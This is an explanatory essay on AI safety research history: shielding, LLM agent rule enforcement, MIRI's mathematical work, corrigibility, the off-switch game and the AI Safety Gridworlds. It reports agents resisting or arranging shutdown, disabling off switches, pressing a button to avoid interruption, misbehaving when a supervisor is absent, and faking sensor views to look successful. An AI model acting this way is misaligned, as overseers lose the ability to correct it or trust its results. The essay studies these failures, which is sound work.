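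To build a shield, a designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and supplies a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. A program combines the two into a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The program then finds the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to one of them.

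Alshiekh and colleagues used a water tank to show why the shield has to look ahead, since acting only when the tank reaches its limit would be too late. The tank must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. Opening it at 93 litres would bring the level to 99 at most, but opening it at 94 could bring it to 100, so the shield keeps the valve shut above 93.

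In another test, a robot on a nine-by-nine grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. After the robot had spent two steps on a bomb, the shield ruled out any move that would keep it there for a third. The robot ranked up to three moves at each step, and the shield selected the first safe one. A desktop computer built this shield in two seconds.

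The shielded robot broke neither rule and learned faster than one without a shield. The researchers also tried an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe moves, but it never reached the others' highest score. An agent can accept a penalty in exchange for other rewards, and it can learn about the penalty only by making an unsafe move. The shield prevents unsafe moves during training as well.

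The method also worked on *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. A neural network played from the images on the screen, and the shield enforced two rules about surfacing without lowering the network's score. But the shield took the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game's simulator rather than from the images. In an ordinary kitchen, some other system would have to supply the equivalent facts accurately.

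The guarantee also depends on the designer's model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the agent wins the game by definition, so the guarantee no longer applies from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues said the main downside of their approach was that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. They thought this was unavoidable, because without such a model there is no way to know which actions to allow.

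### Rules for language-model agents

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models that use tools, such as programs that send email or change a customer's account. A tool call that looks harmless on its own may be unsafe given what came before it. For example, a company might require that its agent never issue a refund before checking the customer's identity.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AGENT-C, a system for enforcing rules of this kind. A developer writes the rules in a special-purpose language, and AGENT-C translates them into logical formulas and constrains what the model can generate while it runs. On several benchmarks, with models of different sizes, the agents followed the rules 100% of the time and the measured rate of harm was zero. They completed at least as many tasks as agents under existing safeguards. These figures come from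 the paper itself and cover only the rules and harms in those benchmarks. The term "shielding" now also appears in the titles of papers on LLM agents, including *MENTOR* (2026).

A rule about the past also needs a reliable record of the past. If an attacker can make it look as though the identity check took place, even a perfect monitor will approve the refund. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal monitoring on recorded attacks from existing security benchmarks. It concluded that rules that depend on an agent's history can't be enforced without trustworthy records of where information came from. Weld and Etzioni had assumed that their planner knew which files were on tape.

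### What the designer has to list in advance

These tools weaken the excuse that safety rules had to remain abstract until more advanced AI existed. By 2000 a programmer could define a rule exactly, enforce it with a known algorithm, and run that algorithm on an ordinary computer if the system was small enough. Shielding later made it possible to enforce such rules on agents whose inner workings nobody had verified. A critic who wanted Friendly AI to include at least one rule an engineer could implement was asking for something possible.

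But in every case a person had listed the relevant states and actions and said which combinations counted as harm. Yudkowsky did not make that assumption, because he was designing for an AI that would find actions its programmers had never imagined, such as making molecular smiley faces. To block such actions, a shield would need a rule that already covered them and a model that predicted when they would occur. Weld and Etzioni's planner could protect paper.tex because the operating system already defined what counts as a file, but nobody had given a computer an equally exact test for harm to a person.

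## Why did some researchers choose abstract mathematics, and what did it produce?

The Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and made technical research its main activity. In October of that year, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed the new strategy with three people who doubted it: Karnofsky and Amodei, who had questioned the Institute's plans two years earlier, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements once all five were happy with the wording.

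### The 2013 conversation

In the full transcript, which MIRI also released, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of taking results to a random AGI project thirty years later and making its AI safe. He said its builders would need to have had safety in mind from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the one that would take the least effort. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other specialised methods, which would have no such architecture.

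Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it, and that building it in from the start would take the least research but the most persuasion. Amodei expected Google to build vision systems within 10 or 20 years that were trained on data and opaque to their makers. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put one inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the vision system made no decisions about what to do. He was asking for much less than a proof about every component. He wanted rigour mainly in the parts that choose actions or rewrite the AI's own code, because a mistake there could change the AI's purpose permanently.

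They also disagreed about what testing can establish. Yudkowsky trusted statistics when the next case comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, as with draws from a barrel, but he did not trust ten thousand simulated trials to predict the first real one. The real world would differ from the simulation, he argued, and a superintelligent AI would differ from the system people had tested. Steinhardt replied that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. He and Amodei also found it implausible that an AI would fill the universe with smiling faces, so they saw less need to protect against that kind of failure.

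Karnofsky thought that people would solve many of the hardest problems better later, with more advanced tools, but Yudkowsky feared that by then there might be no time left. Researchers also disagreed about who should make the problems precise. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in English was enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand the problem to anyone else.

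### A diamond-maker the size of Jupiter

*MIRI's Approach* (2015) explains how MIRI chose problems. Its researchers asked what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had enormous computing power and a very simple goal. They then kept a problem only if they could make mathematical progress on it immediately, if ordinary AI research would probably neglect it, and if people had to solve it before they could trust a machine with it. The last condition matters because a capable AI might eventually do much of the design work, but people shouldn't rely on an unreliable reasoner to design a reliable one.

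MIRI used an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) to explain why testing would not be enough. Bird and Layzell had a computer evolve designs for an oscillating circuit. One design did not use the capacitors, which human engineers consider essential. Its circuit tracks worked as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested their designs in a simulation that left out radio reception, they would never have discovered that a search could find this solution.

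The main example was a Jupiter-sized computer, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, with the goal of making the universe contain as much diamond as possible. The example defined diamond exactly, as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and assumed the computer was as fast as needed. MIRI pointed out that even then, nobody knew what program to write.

Comparison with a program that answers questions about pictures shows what is missing. An indestructible box shows the program pictures, asks the questions and scores the answers. A cut-down version of AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about, could learn to answer well by brute force. It would not need to understand how its hypotheses about the box work, only what scores they predict. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would probably be to open it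 and make it always give top marks.

The diamond-maker has no box to give it a score, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check their bonds. But the brute-force method provides only opaque programs in which nothing is labeled "carbon". Even if a programmer could add a label, it would have to stay accurate when the machine learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Yudkowsky's puzzle about an agent that makes gliders in the Game of Life had the same difficulty.

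MIRI concluded that AI has two types of open problem. For the first type, researchers know a method that would work with unlimited computing power, but they still need a practical one. For the second, they don't know any method, even an impractical one. Most AI researchers worked on the first type, so MIRI chose the second.

MIRI defended its choice of abstract mathematics with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a calculating machine could not play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. Forty-six years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion without searching the whole tree. MIRI argued that a programmer who had never heard of game trees would still not have been ready to write a practical chess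 program. It also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed the theory of computation before electronic computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its formal foundations.

### Does a solution in principle lead to a working one?

The chess example is weaker than it looks. Shannon dismissed the perfect method as far too slow and spent most of his paper on a program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula. Deep Blue's approach descends from that program. Chess also has agreed rules for who wins, and a programmer can improve a bad program by watching it lose. MIRI expected to have neither advantage with a superintelligence.

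Hardly anyone tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but engineers working on very different designs use probability theory to state their assumptions and work out when a method will fail. MIRI wanted to provide similar tools, and said it did not expect anyone to run its ideal algorithms.

AIXI has had less practical influence. MIRI counted it as evidence that people knew how to solve reinforcement learning in principle. MIRI also said that DeepMind's founders took the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, on a related theory, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on AGI. But DeepMind did not try to implement AIXI. MIRI listed language processing among the problems that brute force could solve, while noting that it was nowhere near solved in practice. Engineers have since made great progress on it by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, not by scaling AIXI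 down to fit a real computer.

A theory of the ideal solution has therefore helped some builders, while others succeeded without one. MIRI could accept this, since its main worry was that people would build a powerful AI before they understood it. But the historical examples are mostly about getting a machine to work, and they give much less evidence about whether a theory of ideal reasoning would make a machine safe.

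### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

One of MIRI's simplified problems concerned an AI that builds its own replacement. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it creates further agents like itself, and describes the problem as how the original can trust them to keep similar goals. The easiest version to study involves an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe.

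Call the agent's formal system T, and suppose T includes ordinary arithmetic and enough axioms to describe the agent's actions. The agent considers building a successor that uses the same system and the same rule but finds proofs faster. It must first prove that this is safe, so it tries the following argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Therefore, whatever the successor does, T proves that it is safe.
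3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

The third step relies on the principle that anything T proves is true. A mathematician who uses T believes this, but the agent has to prove it inside T. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T can prove P itself.

The argument uses a self-referential sentence S, which is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".

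- If T proves S, then T also proves that it does, because arithmetic is strong enough to check a proof. Putting this together with S gives a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
- Combining that with the supposition, T proves "if T proves S, then P". This is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
- T therefore also proves that it proves S, and from S it obtains P.

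For the agent, P is "this action is safe". It can justify the third step of its argument only for actions it has already proved safe, so it can build a successor that chooses from a list of actions it has checked in advance. But the point of a faster successor was to find proofs the agent had not found. The agent also can't solve the problem by having T assume its own reliability. If P is "0 = 1", the theorem shows that T would then prove 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove that any action is safe.

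A stronger system partly avoids the problem. Let T+1 be T with the added axiom that everything T proves is true. An agent that uses T+1 can trust a successor that uses T, but that successor can trust only something weaker than T. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms can produce a hundred generations of successors before the axioms run out.

A reviewer of MIRI's work suggested this method, since designers can add as many axioms as they like. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI had no plans to run arithmetical agents and was not simply refusing to pick a big number. He considered the obstacle a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning and wanted to find the cause. But he agreed with another reviewer that agents that reason with probabilities would probably not face a similar problem, since humans trust themselves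 most of the time without proof.

### Self-trust in a proof assistant

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement part of this theory in HOL4, a proof assistant in the HOL family. Kumar and other colleagues had already defined within HOL what it means for a statement to be provable in HOL. According to MIRI, they had also shown that any statement provable in HOL is true in every model of HOL, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms.

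*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses this result to let an outer copy of HOL trust an inner one. It constructs a model of HOL inside HOL and gives an algorithm that produces theorems relating a statement's meaning in that model to its ordinary meaning outside. If the outer system establishes that the inner one proves a statement, the earlier result shows that the statement is true in the model, and the new theorems show that it is also true outside the model.

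Löb's theorem allows this because the outer system assumes something the inner one does not, namely that a "large cardinal" exists. This is an infinity so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists. Like the extra axiom in T+1, this assumption cannot justify a further level of trust inside the inner system. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended their method with model polymorphism, which lets a designer use the same kind of reasoning several times. They had in mind a system that could replace every part of itself, including the part that makes replacements, and still always obey a safety property.

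They did not build such a system. An external reviewer quoted by Soares noted that the paper contained no case study and that the approach might fail in unpredictable ways at a larger scale. The researchers had formalised what counts as a proof but apparently had not written an executable program inside HOL for checking one. A self-updating system would need such a program to check its replacement's proofs. Soares agreed. Kumar was leading a follow-up project, but progress was slow because HOL itself needed further development.

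An older survey, *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, had argued that this kind of self-reference was undoubtedly interesting, but that nobody had adequately shown it to be useful in practice. Soares hoped to encourage developers of verification tools to support self-modifying systems; he did not plan to build AI out of theorem provers. The project turned part of an abstract argument into working code, but that code is for reasoning about HOL and does not help anyone state what a safe AI should do.

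### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Someone who has not computed a distant digit of π would probably give it a one-in-ten chance of being 5. Ordinary probability theory does not permit this, because the digit follows from the definition of π and every logical consequence must have a probability of 1. The theory describes a reasoner who has already made every possible deduction, but a real AI has limited time and may have to guess the result of a long calculation or predict what its own code will do.

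By early 2016, MIRI's researchers had approached this problem from two directions. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method that respects logical relations, for example by never letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a method that learns from patterns, such as how often each digit of π has appeared so far. According to Soares, the simple ways of doing these two things seemed incompatible. *Logical Induction* (2016) achieved both with one criterion, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a short account of it.

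The criterion treats the reasoner as a stock market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for every share each day and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%.

Bad probabilities give traders a way to make money. If a claim and its negation each sell for 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar. Or if "this digit is 5" trades at 30 cents for digit after digit, when only one digit in ten is a 5, a trader who keeps selling receives 30 cents a share and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader may wait a long time for someone to compute the digits, but the eventual profit has no limit.

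A market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and a finite tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it. A polynomial-time strategy's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. Without this limit, a trader could work out every digit and beat any market that had not.

The construction relies on the fact that for any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades because they already seem right. An algorithm can list all the traders and combine their trades into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day. The algorithm then sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit. Every trader is eventually included, so none can go on making money forever.

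*Logical Induction* proves that such a market also has ten other properties its designers wanted. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "outpace" deduction, meaning that they learn to give theorems high probabilities before anyone proves them. They also have strong probabilistic trust in their own reasoning, which Soares presented as a recent success in avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. The theory describes beliefs but not goals, so an AI could have this kind of trust and still competently pursue a terrible goal.

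Given enough time, a computer running the algorithm would produce each day's prices. But the algorithm finds them by brute-force search while simulating an ever-growing list of traders, which is far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also doesn't cover how good the prices will be on any particular day. No program could compute, for every sentence, a day by which the market would have priced it near $1 if it is provable and near zero if it is refutable. Such a program would let a computer separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

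### Twelve reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky directed, tried to assess the quality of this research. MIRI submitted five recent results. The reviewers were four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Steinhardt and Amodei, and eight outsiders (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). None of the outsiders saw the logical induction result, which MIRI considered its most impressive work, because it was unpublished and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential.

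Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The paper on HOL was an exception, and its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

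In a discussion of "Inductive Coherence", one reviewer objected that a method that lists every possible proof takes exponential time and would become unmanageable before it gave any reasonable probabilities. Soares replied that earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so to him "doubly exponential" mostly meant "computable", which was progress. The same objection and reply could apply to logical induction.

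An adviser had a more serious objection, which a faster algorithm would not remove. The adviser argued that a guarantee about what a system will eventually learn describes its power more than its safety. A system could miss a pattern and still be safe if it recognised its own uncertainty, and a system with the guarantee might be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would correct the mistake. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave the example of double Q-learning, a training method that corrects the overoptimism of an earlier one and improved actual programs' performance. Soares thought this research was worthwhile but expected others to do it without MIRI's help.

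Another adviser doubted that practical AI would reason by proving theorems, in which case its designers might never encounter Löb's obstacle. Soares replied that if an AI's rules of thumb approximate an ideal method that doesn't work, they probably won't work very well either. This argument assumes that the rules approximate that particular ideal. A neural network could be reliable without approximating a theorem prover, or unreliable for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem.

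Soares had predicted most of this. Before the reviews began, he gave an 8% chance that outside reviewers would rate "Asymptotic Convergence" as good and a 20% chance for "Inductive Coherence". MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm is only weak evidence against the research, though it isn't evidence for it either. Yudkowsky, who judged the work by a different standard, wrote beforehand that hard proofs were a sign that MIRI was "flailing around" and that any technique fit for a real AI would probably have a very simple core. To him, the main benefit was in stating problems, such as how to give an AI an off switch, clearly enough for people to see that they were open.

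Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 and decided against the $1.5 million a year that would have let MIRI grow as fast as possible. It was unsure of its assessment, valued MIRI's early work on matching AI's goals to human ones, and wanted more people to work on the subject. A year later it committed $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017). These grants supported the whole organisation, so they don't show how highly Open Philanthropy rated any theorem.

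Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda before the first grant. In 2017 he estimated that mature results would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI (AI that does what they want) if there was little other safety research to rely on, and about a 10% chance once he accounted for the other research. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit.

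Dewey saw more promise in training an AI to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when it meets something unfamiliar. He also counted the lack of interest from most AI researchers against MIRI's ideas, though he admitted that such evidence could mislead. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was an important advance in philosophy, though few philosophers had taken it up either. He still wanted some of the research to continue, because a 10% chance was worth something and hardly anyone else would do it.

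Soares replied that he did not expect an AGI's code to be bug-free or proven safe. He worried about small early decisions that cause trouble for decades. The designers of the C programming language, for instance, marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers have dealt with the resulting security holes ever since. He hoped a better theory of reasoning would help designers avoid such mistakes. Amodei favoured a more practical approach. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought the most valuable safety research also helps solve present-day problems, and that people can do it the same way as any other machine learning research.

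### Software, secrecy and a turn to policy

In a 2018 strategy update, MIRI described research directions it had begun in 2017, with the same aim as before but new methods. Engineers wrote software to test theoretical ideas. They hoped to find a new foundation for optimisation (the search for good solutions) that would be easier to understand than neural network training. They often worked in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. MIRI also continued its older theoretical research.

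The update called the aim of both programmes "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Its example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians in 1700 but which a student today can learn to reason about correctly. By this standard, logical induction was a success, because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. The update acknowledged that "ML researchers aren't running around using logical induction" and said that they weren't supposed to.

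MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its researchers said they thought more freely when they did not have to worry that an idea might help someone build a dangerous AI. Publishing would be safe if the work resembled interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors without speeding up calculations. But the work might instead resemble probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning, and MIRI could not tell in advance which it would be. MIRI accepted that secrecy would make its work harder for donors to judge. The policy also prevented critics from checking whether the new research was any less abstract than the old.

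By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had concluded that the new programme had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its main reason was lack of time, which does not make the theorems any less true. MIRI thought that alignment research, including work of this kind, was very unlikely to succeed before someone built an AI that humans could not control, so it would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards such systems.

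A few people still work on the theory. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated technical note, considers an agent that does not know exactly what its future self will choose. It finds that a small error in this knowledge adds an equally small amount to the error in the final result. The agent is still not guaranteed to produce successors like itself unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

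A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about a later research agenda on tiling agents, asked whether the Löbian obstacle was worth the extra difficulty. The commenter agreed that it mattered for an AI that keeps rewriting itself until it becomes superintelligent, but was more excited about designs in which one part of the learning algorithm never changes and the rest can still become very powerful. Such an AI would not need to prove that each new version of its whole self was trustworthy.

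## Did small games and experiments make the shutdown problem workable?

In 2013, Yudkowsky said that writing a utility function that makes an AI accept being suspended was a hard open problem. He and three colleagues soon tried to write one. Their paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), calls an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. Such an AI tolerates changes to its goals, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they have broken, and builds other systems only if they are corrigible too.

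To get something they could analyse mathematically, they reduced this to an agent with a shutdown button. They did not expect anyone to fit real AIs with their design. Their list of requirements for the agent's utility function was short:

1. It makes the agent shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
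4. It makes the agent build helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

Any programmer can make a simple program stop at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when an agent is intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building a successor without one.

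Soares and colleagues thought that penalising such behaviour was the wrong approach, because an agent that loses points for deception still has a reason to look for ways of influencing people that its definition of deception does not cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never had a reason to look for ways of influencing people.

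### How many points should shutdown be worth?

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The simplest utility function scores the agent on its normal work if nobody presses the button, and on shutting down if somebody does. The designer then has to choose how many points to give for shutting down.

Suppose the normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers are 50% likely to press the button. With some effort, which costs 1 point of work if nobody presses it, the agent can change that probability to 10% or 90%. Its expected scores are:

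| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely (10%) | Make pressing likely (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutdown is worth 4 points, the agent interferes to stay on. If it is worth 20, the agent tries to get itself switched off, and if it cannot reach the button, it may do something harmful so that its programmers will press it. Only the score in the middle row avoids both problems, and it stops working as soon as the value of the normal work changes, for instance because the agent wins a lottery.

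The balance therefore has to adjust itself. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that minded would try to take control of the detonator, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent. The 2015 version replaces the agent's score after a press with

shutdown score + (expected normal score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses).

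The agent calculates both expectations after its first action. The first compensates it for the work it will miss, and the second cancels whatever it expected to gain from shutting down. It expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any work to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because nothing it does afterwards can alter the correction.

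These proofs take only a few lines, but Soares and colleagues found two cases in which the agent behaves badly. In one, it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. With slightly more effort, it could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't. Machines that can't stop might lower its shutdown score by 1,000 points, but they also lower the *expected* shutdown score by the same amount. The formula subtracts that expectation, so the agent loses nothing, and the design fails the fourth requirement completely.

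In the other case, the agent's normal work is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal score "if nobody presses" is 10. The formula gives the agent that 10 even after tails, so the agent builds the arm. An agent like this might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case except the best one.

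Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but the machinery problem seemed central to the method. They also weren't sure how much effort an agent should put into keeping its button working. An agent willing to put in any amount might use up valuable resources checking the button again and again. They hadn't defined shutdown for an agent partway through constructing a building either, when halting every crane at once could endanger people nearby.

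They concluded that no solution existed. Their work was still more concrete than the proposals of 2001 and 2004, because a reader could check the utility function and find the exact case in which it failed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) later described a safety layer designed to add corrigibility to any agent that maximises utility. The layer gives the agent a reason to protect the layer's key parts. Holtman developed the proofs alongside a working simulator. The proofs hold in what Holtman called "non-hostile universes", so they don't cover environments with forces strong enough to break the safety features.

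### A robot that isn't sure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley, changed what the agent knows. Its robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. Like the AI in *Creating Friendly AI*, the robot treats a human's objection as evidence.

The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act without allowing the human to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who never errs approves the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth half of 10,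 or 5, on average.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot benefits because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, the robot carries out a good action less often and a bad one more often, so waiting is worth 5(1 − *e*) − 3*e*, or 5 − 8*e*. This is less than the 2 points for acting at once when *e* exceeds 0.375. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They thought it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car is fairly sure of what it should do and the toddler is not a good judge.

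The robot must calculate these values from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If it becomes 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.4 and waiting for a human who errs with probability *e* is worth 9 − 9.6*e*, so it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 6.25% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good will not defer to anyone who might wrongly stop it. It may also misjudge the human. If it is 50% sure that the action is good and thinks a perfect judge errs half the time, it values waiting at 1 instead of 5 and disables the switch.

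In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. They called the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the incentive easier to calculate, but the robot's estimates of those statistics can still be wrong.

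Soares and colleagues had already explained how uncertainty can fail to help. In their example, an AI is designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI learns from people whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging them. It is uncertain about which drug to use, but it has no doubts about the method its designers gave it for finding out what is good, and their mistake was in that method.

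Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers must represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. They also noted that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself whether to stop.

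"The Off-Switch Game" also studies something slightly different from corrigibility. Its robot obeys because it expects the human to know better, whereas a corrigible agent has to stop even if it is sure the human is wrong. The first design is risky if the robot overestimates its own judgement, and the second is risky if the person giving the orders is unfit to do so, such as a toddler.

### Turning demands into tests

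In 2016 Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which presented several safety problems to machine learning researchers. In one, a robot must carry a box across a room without breaking a vase that its instructions do not mention. One suggestion was to penalise the robot for any difference between what happens when it acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. Another was to have the robot treat its stated reward as evidence about the true one, much like the robot in the off-switch game.

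Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind then released *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. They cited Weld and Etzioni's planner as an example of writing out every safety constraint by hand, which they considered laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale. They wanted agents with general habits of safe behaviour, and built the environments to test whether an agent had them.

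Each environment therefore keeps two scores. The agent sees its reward and learns from it, while a hidden "performance" score reflects what the designers want. In most tests of this kind, an agent can get a high reward by doing something that lowers its performance score.

The off-switch environment is a warehouse where a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through a cell where the robot has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the episode ends at step 100. The robot can disable this interruption by detouring to a button, which makes the route 12 steps long. The step counts come from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid.

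On the direct route, the robot scores 42 if nothing interrupts it and −100 if an interruption leaves it stuck, for an average of −29. Taking the detour to press the button guarantees 38, so a robot that maximises reward presses it. The performance score counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route scores 42 and the detour scores 38. A robot that neither seeks nor avoids interruption should not press the button.

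Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the grid for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow ignored it, a difference that theory had predicted. A2C estimates an action's value from what follows under its current behaviour, including interruptions. Rainbow estimates what the action would be worth if it could always choose the best move next. When an interruption overrides Rainbow's move and keeps the agent in place, this does not lower the estimated value of the move it had selected, as long as the program records the move that actually took place. The researchers had to change their code slightly for this to work.

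Rainbow therefore passed without learning anything about people or switches. It did badly in other environments, so this one good score would have been a poor guide to how safely it behaved in general. In one of those environments, a supervisor is present half the time and punishes the robot for taking a shortcut. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. In another, the robot is supposed to water tomatoes but can alter its own view so that every plant looks watered, and both algorithms did that instead.

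Leike and colleagues considered the grids a minimal check, because an algorithm that fails in a tiny warehouse is unlikely to succeed in a real one. They warned that training an agent on the hidden score would not count as progress, and that each hidden score fits only its own environment. Researchers were still using the grids in 2026, now to test language models, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*.

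### Training agents not to prefer a longer run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of the problem in the table above. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the theorem as covering an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about tampering with the button only for its results. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

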